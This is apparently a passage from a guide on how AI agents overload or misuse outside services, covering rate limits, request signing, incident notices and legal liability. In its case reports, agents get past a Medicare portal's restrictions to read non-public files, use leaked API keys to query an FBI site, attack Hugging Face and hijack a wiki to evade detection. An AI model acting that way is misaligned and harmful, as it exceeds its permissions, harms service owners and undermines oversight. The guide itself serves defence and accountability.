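| Contribution rules | Unreviewed pull requests and reports | Extra steps, some good work refused |
| Clear errors | Useless retries | Almost none |

Maven Central currently limits only the top few percent of its consumers and plans to lower the thresholds over time. According to Sonatype's *429 Too Many Requests and Maven Central consumption limits*, the first blocks are short to give callers a chance to investigate, but repeated overuse can lead to blocks of up to 30 days. Sonatype says many organisations don't respond until the blocks become disruptive, so the short ones may be too easy to overlook.

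These limits have stopped work at companies that did nothing unusual. Harness, which runs software builds for customers, sends many customers' requests through the same network addresses. On 17 June 2026, their combined downloads exceeded Maven Central's new limit. Maven Central blocked each affected address for about 30 minutes, and builds that needed Java packages failed, according to Harness's *Cloud builds are failing with 429 Too Many Requests error* (2026). Sonatype then replaced the block with a warning for Harness's addresses. Customers of two other build services had similar failures, according to CircleCI's *Resolved* and Bitrise's *What's up with Maven Central?* (2026).

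A limit per account would avoid punishing one customer for another's downloads, but it requires people to sign in. GitHub's *Updated rate limits for unauthenticated requests* (2025) announced tighter limits for anonymous callers after an increase in scraping, while signed-in users kept higher ones. GitHub may now also require sign-in for some downloads of public code during periods of unusual traffic, which can break scripts that have worked without an account for years.

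Automatic limits can also restrict legitimate users. In August 2024, GitHub wrongly classified fewer than 0.1% of its users as part of a traffic surge, and they had connection problems for up to five hours (GitHub, 2024). GitHub later found that emergency rules left over from old incidents were blocking people who had made only a few requests, according to Briefly's *GitHub Reworks Layered Defenses After Legacy Protections Block Legitimate Traffic*. Giving every emergency rule an expiry date would prevent this second problem.

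**Caching.** The lookup service can store its answer for the newspaper's town and return it without searching the database again. The 20,000 daily requests then take much less work, although the server must still receive and answer each one. A cache on the caller's side removes most of the requests, which is why Sonatype asks companies to keep local copies of packages. Small companies may not have anyone to run such a cache. Stored replies can also be out of date, so the owner should set a short expiry time for anything that may need an urgent correction.

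Programs normally identify themselves in the User-Agent header. Sonatype asks tool makers to put a specific name there instead of their programming library's default. This helps identify honest callers, but anyone can copy the name.

A signature is harder to fake. The operator creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one on its website. For each request, the harness uses the private key to sign the destination and the time, and adds the signature as a header. The service fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches. An internet standard, HTTP Message Signatures, defines the format. Signing the time lets the service reject old requests that someone has copied and sent again.

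If operators sign their agents' requests, the service's owner can give each operator its own limit, whatever addresses its agents use, and knows whom to contact about a problem. A valid signature doesn't show that the agent is well behaved, and an operator who wants to avoid the limits can leave requests unsigned. Signing is useful only if the owner treats signed requests better, for example with a higher limit. If the owner refuses unsigned requests, students, hobbyists and people who need to read anonymously may lose access while large AI companies keep theirs.

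**Paid access.** After its customers' builds failed, Harness began negotiating a commercial agreement with Sonatype for higher limits and advance notice of changes. This seems reasonable, because a company that makes money from heavy use would pay for part of it. But if Harness passes the cost on, its customers will pay more for the same downloads. A small volunteer service that charges for access also has to issue invoices and answer complaints, which may take more time than the money is worth.

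Maven Central has started charging some publishers too. *Maven Central publishing limits* announced that from 11 August 2026 Sonatype would cap organisations that exceeded the free publishing allowance, unless they paid or obtained an exemption. Since 1 October, Sonatype has also required a paid plan for any package that supports a company's commercial product or service, regardless of volume (Sonatype, 2026). A small firm that publishes one free package to help customers use its service would apparently have to pay.

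Publishing limits can also affect some kinds of software more than others. A developer replying to Fox in a discussion group explained that a library written with Kotlin Multiplatform needs separate files for about 15 platforms, whereas a typical Java library needs one. The same limit is therefore roughly ten times tighter for the Kotlin library. An owner should test a proposed limit against past records from every group of users before enforcing it.

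**Sign-up checks.** Limits on new accounts, a waiting period before the first publication and a manual review of unusual accounts all make a flood like the one at RubyGems slower and easier to stop. These checks mainly inconvenience newcomers. A class of 30 students registering from one school address may look just like someone creating accounts in bulk, so the service should offer a way to ask for help. It is usually better to let new accounts read freely and delay only publishing.

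Automatic suspensions also need exceptions. On 26 May 2026, GitHub's account review system suspended the account that GitHub Actions uses, and no new runs could start for 96 minutes. GitHub has since exempted a list of service accounts from suspension by that system.

Some owners also put a check on downloads. In the comments on Slashdot's *Open Source Registries Join Linux Foundation Working Group to Address Machine-Generated Traffic*, a maintainer describes making people answer a question before downloading, because build systems from around the world were overloading the server. People can still get the software, but every automated build that relied on the download has to keep its own copy.

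**Contribution rules.** A project can require contributors to discuss a change before opening a pull request, limit newcomers to one or two open requests, and ask for a named person who has read the code and will answer questions. Limits on open requests don't require maintainers to judge whether AI wrote the code, which is often impossible, but they also slow down productive newcomers. A complete ban on AI contributions is simple to state, but it mostly stops people who are honest about using AI, and the project loses their good fixes.

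The rules should be in the repository, where an agent is likely to read them before it starts. This won't stop an agent that ignores instructions, but some agents follow them. When the DN42 volunteers told the agent to ask its owner for permission, it did, although this didn't prevent the later trouble.

**Clear errors.** A service that refuses a request should return the correct status code and tell the client how long to wait and how to use the service less. An incorrect code can make an overload worse. On 5 May 2026, a GitHub system was creating new machines when it hit an internal rate limit. GitHub's software was supposed to slow down, but it didn't because it failed to recognise the response code. About 13.5% of jobs that requested a standard machine failed.

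The lookup service could send the newspaper this invented response once it has made 1,000 requests in a day:

```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
Retry-After: 82080
Content-Type: application/json

{
  "error": "daily_limit_reached",
  "limit": 1000,
  "reason": "999 of 1000 requests repeated an earlier one",
  "advice": "Coordinates rarely change. Save the first reply."
}
```

A program can act on the status code and the waiting time, and a person or agent repairing the website can use the advice. The text should state only facts about the service, because an agent that receives orders in an error message may reasonably suspect a prompt injection, as DeepSeek's model did with the version hook. Details of the limit can also help an abusive caller stay just below it, but the caller's usage then still stays within the limit.

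At 20,000 page views spread evenly over the day, the newspaper would reach the limit after 72 minutes, and the weather would disappear from its front page until midnight. This would inconvenience readers who had done nothing wrong, but it would finally give the newspaper's operator a reason to look at the lookup code.

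## Tracing an incident, telling those affected and deciding who pays

When the newspaper's operator traces the lookup service's refusals to the faulty code, the operator has more to do than fix it. The volunteers still don't know why one website sent them 20,000 requests a day, and the false weather station is still in the forecast service's directory.

### The order of work

The operator should first stop the agent and everything it started, including subagents, scripts, scheduled jobs and servers. At the newspaper, the agent finished long ago, so the operator should stop the code on the front page. Pausing a machine is better than deleting it, because deleting it destroys evidence.

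Next, the operator should revoke the agent's credentials, but only after creating a separate clean-up key, since the service may accept cancellations only from the same account. Revoking a key may leave open sessions running, so the operator has to close those too. If the agent used a key that it found somewhere, only the key's owner can revoke it, so the operator has to tell the owner at once.

The operator should then switch off automatic deletion and copy the logs to storage that the agent can't change. Cloud providers and outside services keep some records for only a few weeks, so it's worth downloading those the same day.

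The operator should be able to use the logs, invoices, lockfiles and sent emails to list every outside system the agent touched. For each one, the operator records what the agent read, changed or left behind. Failed attempts belong on the list because they may have set off alarms or used up someone's quota. Reconstructing this later can be expensive. OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

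The operator should notify each service owner as soon as it's clear that the agent affected their system, without waiting for a complete list of affected systems. The operator should also offer to help with the repair, but ask before changing anything. For example, the newspaper could delete its false station itself, but the forecast service may first want to check which customers received the station's readings.

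The last step is to change the control that failed. The newspaper checked the temperature shown on the page but never counted requests, so it needs a test that counts them over a simulated day of visitors. The operator should also search older projects for the same mistake.

### What a useful notice contains

A notice should let the owner find the activity in their own logs and decide what to do about it. This invented example is addressed to the lookup service:

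```
From:      J. Ortiz, local newspaper, phone 555 0142
Subject:   Our website sent you 20,000 needless requests a day

What:      Code written by our AI agent looked up the same town
           on every page view.
When:      2 November 09:40 to 15 November 16:10, UTC
Find it:   address 203.0.113.24
Data:      We read public coordinates and changed nothing.
Now:       Stopped. We have saved the coordinates.
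Unknown:   Whether our test website also sent requests.
You:       You can lift any block on our address.
Offer:     Our request log, and payment for the extra traffic.
Update:    17 November, or sooner if you reply.
```

The notice can go out early because it includes a line about what is still unknown. If the agent left behind a security hole or a file, the notice should mention it near the top, with instructions for closing the hole or removing the file. Details that would help an attacker should go only to the owner.

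Many websites list a security contact in a file called security.txt. The operator should ask for a reply within a day and try another route, such as the telephone, if none comes.

### The Services Australia case

Services Australia, which runs Australia's public health insurance programme, Medicare, has a portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past the portal's restrictions and read files that weren't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, released by a minister in November, to reconstruct what happened next. It dates the access to 19 June because Australian time is ahead of UTC. If a notice omits the time zone, the system's owner can end up checking the wrong day's logs.

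| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the access to OpenAI's internal record of it (by 12 August) | Up to 54 days |
| From that record to OpenAI's email (10 September) | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the agency's first look at it | About 36 hours |
| From then until the agency took the portal offline (15 September) | About 4 days |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It emailed its report to a mailbox for public tip-offs, which the agency's security staff check once a day. A weekend then passed before they began to verify the report. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email.

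The email's contents were reasonably good. OpenAI described the flaw and the kinds of files the model had read, mentioned a small test file it had created, and offered a briefing with evidence. It also said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. The main problems were the delay and the choice of mailbox.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, explained both at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company had waited to learn more of the facts. It had contacted technical staff because it saw the matter as technical, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he now thought it "better to inform, even with partial information". He also agreed that the agency might never have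 discovered the breach without the email. This is probably the best argument for early notice, because an owner who doesn't know about a flaw can't fix it. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had reported a newer incident to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours.

There is some reason to wait for the facts, since early accounts are often wrong. In September the deputy prime minister said that the agent's contact with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public. But a notice can mark a fact as provisional, and the system's owner can start checking logs in the meantime.

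Sources still disagree about whether the model accessed credentials. OpenAI said in its email that there was no evidence it had, but the Portuguese business newspaper Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that it read some. The government's review might settle this, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the government published only the review's recommendations in November, not its findings.

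The emails also show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides agreed. Delaying publication makes sense while a flaw is open, but he wrote this three days after the portal had gone offline. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

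### Working out whose agent it was

Services Australia knew whom to ask because OpenAI had written to it. Most service owners have only their own logs, which may not identify the operator.

The requests often come from a cloud company's address. The company can match an address and a time to a customer, but it generally won't name that customer to a stranger without a court order. It may pass on a complaint, though. The owner should promptly send the cloud company's abuse desk the addresses, the exact times in UTC and a few sample requests, because cloud companies reassign addresses and delete old records.

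An account name can also identify the wrong person. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes agents that searched the web for exposed API keys and used them to get data from an FBI site for public crime statistics. In the site's logs, those requests would appear to come from the people who had leaked their keys. The researchers cited in the article also linked some of the activity to Vanderbilt University, where a public statistics page recorded tens of thousands of requests to one campus news address. These requests contained the agents' queries and one person's key.

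If an agent doesn't identify itself, investigators may have to rely on how it writes. After a report on the agents that took over the German wiki DseWiki, volunteers searched for other sites with the same odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that the volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a school chemistry wiki. They couldn't tell who ran most of the agents, and nobody had independently confirmed many of the finds. Matching phrases may not identify who ran an agent, because two companies may use the same model and anyone who has read the report can imitate the phrases.

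A match in style is therefore a good reason to ask a company about an incident, but a poor basis for accusing it in public. The company can search its records for the owner's address at the times in question. If it confirms its involvement, that is strong evidence. A denial is weaker evidence, because the company may not have kept the records or searched them properly.

### What incident databases record

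Public databases collect reports of harm involving AI. An entry in the AI Incident Database typically has a short description, a date, links to news reports, and the names of the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and those harmed. It can also include the company's response. The database's *Incident 1668* (2026) covers the DseWiki case and notes that OpenAI disputed the description of the activity as hacking.

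The entry also mistakenly lists DseWiki, the website that the agents misused, as one of the AI systems implicated. A researcher who counts incidents by AI system would therefore wrongly include DseWiki.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a similar monitor, and its entry on the same case has a larger error. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* says, in a summary labelled as AI-generated, that the incident began in May 2023, three years too early. The AI Incident Database gives 24 May 2026, but the investigators had found attempts to edit a public wiki from 11 May, so this may be the date of only one event in a longer series.

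Both databases depend largely on news reports, so they miss most side effects that never reach the news. They are useful for finding cases but not for estimating how often agents cause harm. Readers should check each case's date and parties against the original reports. An owner who submits an incident can prevent some errors by giving exact dates and saying which facts are unconfirmed.

### Who may bear the loss

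Whoever first suffers a loss bears it, unless a contract or court shifts it to someone else or someone volunteers to cover it. Besides the operator and the service owner, responsibility may fall on the *agent developer*, which builds the harness and its tools, or the *model provider*, which supplies the language model. In the Medicare case, OpenAI was the operator, agent developer and model provider. The newspaper bought its agent from one company and perhaps its model from another, so responsibility is harder to divide.

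| Party | Reason to make it pay | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Chose the task, supplied the keys, agreed to the service's terms | May be unidentifiable or have no money |
| Agent developer | Chose the tools and default limits | Contract limits, settings that the operator changed |
| Model provider | Trained the model and can correct it for every customer | Contract limits, little knowledge of each customer's systems |
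| Service owner | Left a known flaw open or set no limits | Did not agree to the use |

Contracts determine who pays most bills. A paid service's terms usually make the customer responsible for all use of the customer's key, so the newspaper owes the forecast service $1,200 even though nobody at the newspaper intended the requests. The newspaper could try to recover the money from the agent developer or model provider, but their terms commonly exclude liability for such losses or cap it at a small sum.

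A refund in these circumstances is usually a favour. AWS cut the DN42 operator's reported bill by 71%, but that doesn't oblige it to treat the next customer the same way. An operator seeking a refund should first stop the spending, then send the provider a timeline, the relevant logs and an explanation of the fix. A volunteer service has no bill to reduce, so the operator has to be the one to offer compensation.

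The lookup volunteers might instead sue for *negligence*, which doesn't require a contract. In most common-law countries, they would have to show that the newspaper owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused a loss the law recognises. The newspaper never counted its requests, which would be good evidence of carelessness. But courts often refuse compensation for financial losses that don't result from injury or property damage. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court ruled for this reason that businesses could not recover income they had lost because of a nearby gas leak.

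### Interference with computers

American owners have also used *trespass to chattels*, an old claim for interfering with someone's movable property. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), Bidder's Edge, which compared online auctions, sent a program to eBay's site about 100,000 times a day. eBay put this at no more than 1.53% of its requests. eBay had asked Bidder's Edge to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but it switched to others. A federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop, reasoning that other companies would copy it if it were allowed to continue and that their combined load could damage eBay's service. The order was preliminary, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review it.

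The California Supreme Court set a stricter test in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent six critical emails over almost two years to up to 35,000 staff. Intel's computers handled the emails without difficulty, but the company lost working time while staff read them and tried to block them. The court ruled for the former employee by four votes to three, because the claim requires damage to the computer system or impairment of its functioning, and lost working time does not count as either.

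In California, the owner of a server that an agent slowed down therefore has a much better claim than a maintainer who spent a weekend reading an agent's pull requests. The lookup volunteers would need records showing that the newspaper's requests slowed their service or threatened to. Other states and countries have their own rules.

### Agents in a user's account

Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity concerns an agent that acts with its user's permission but against the service owner's wishes. Perplexity's browser, Comet, can log into a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025, claiming Perplexity accessed the accounts covertly and ignored requests to stop. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon also says Comet's agent posed as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied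 that Amazon wanted to block agents because they don't look at its ads.

In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which requires intentional access without authorisation and losses of at least $5,000 within a year. The court found that the users, not Perplexity, had likely accessed Amazon's computers. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court let the ruling stand on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*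 (2026).

The ruling decides only that Amazon should not have its temporary ban. Amazon's claims about covert access and security risks are still unproven, and the lawsuit continues. The court did not decide who would pay if an agent like Comet overloaded a shop or ordered the wrong goods. Its reasoning depends on Comet needing a user's direction, so it may not apply to an agent that chooses for itself which services to enter.

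### Operator or developer

People who would hold the operator responsible point out that the operator chooses the task, supplies the keys and can set limits. A developer can't know that one customer's key reaches a production database. If developers had to pay for every customer's carelessness, they might charge more or withdraw useful tools, and operators would have less reason to be careful. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports a related point from the Ninth Circuit, which said that the ban on Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

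There are also reasons to make the developer pay. An operator can't inspect how the developer trained its model, and a small newspaper can't test the model thousands of times. The developer can correct a dangerous default for all its customers at once. It may also have advertised the agent as able to work unsupervised, and it usually has more money. The AI researcher Toby Walsh goes further and wants the heads of AI companies to face criminal liability, because he thinks no fine is large enough to affect them.

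Dividing the loss according to which control failed would probably be fairest. The newspaper should pay for never counting its requests. If the harness had ignored a spending limit the newspaper had set, the developer should pay. The service owner's security matters too, but it's a weak excuse. The Medicare portal was old, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated", but the portal's restrictions had blocked the agent before it found a way past them.

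California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. Neither the newspaper nor the developer could therefore blame the agent's autonomy, but the law doesn't make the newspaper automatically liable or divide the loss between the two.

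The European Union has made it easier to claim against developers, but only for certain losses. Its Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The previous rules still apply to older products.

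Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for injury, property damage, or destroyed or corrupted data. Property and data used only for work are excluded. If a defect in a commercial agent erased someone's family photographs, that person might have a claim against its developer. The lookup volunteers' bandwidth and the newspaper's forecast bill would not qualify. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which protects most hobbyist maintainers. A company that builds such software into its product can still be liable. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

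### Duties to report an incident

As of December 2026, there seems to be no general duty to report that an agent overloaded a registry or ran up a bill. Existing duties mostly cover more serious harm. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report critical safety incidents, which it defines mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or property. If an agent leaks personal data, EU privacy law usually gives its operator 72 hours to tell the regulator. A contract may also require notice.

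Australia is planning a broader duty. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare incident. Under one of them, it need only "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this recommendation creates no duty and sets no start date, although CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027. OpenAI has told the parliamentary inquiry that it would support mandatory reporting.

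The review also recommends considering an offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from causing harm. The threat of prosecution might make companies more careful, but it could also make them slower to admit an incident. The review therefore also suggests legal protection for companies that promptly report incidents and near misses.

No court has ruled on whether the Medicare access was legal. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that the agent broke no current law, but it also reports that the federal police never opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

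### Losses that nobody recovers

Volunteer time is the loss least likely to be repaid. Volunteers have no invoice to show for an evening of cleaning up, and the amounts are usually too small to justify a lawsuit. Reversing DseWiki's unwanted edits one by one might take 42 hours, worth $2,100 at $50 an hour. That is less than the $5,000 loss the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires, and probably less than a lawyer would cost.

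Users of the service are even less likely to get compensation. The people who couldn't register at RubyGems for four days in May lost time or gave up, and nobody knows who most of them were. The service's owner may also lose contributors who are tired of dealing with agents.

An operator can still pay for some of this voluntarily. The owner should record the hours and extra hosting costs from the first day, because even a willing operator needs to know how much to pay. The newspaper could use its request log to estimate its share of the lookup service's costs, then pay the volunteers that amount plus something for the time they spent finding the problem. If they refuse money, it could offer a few days of a programmer's time on work they choose.
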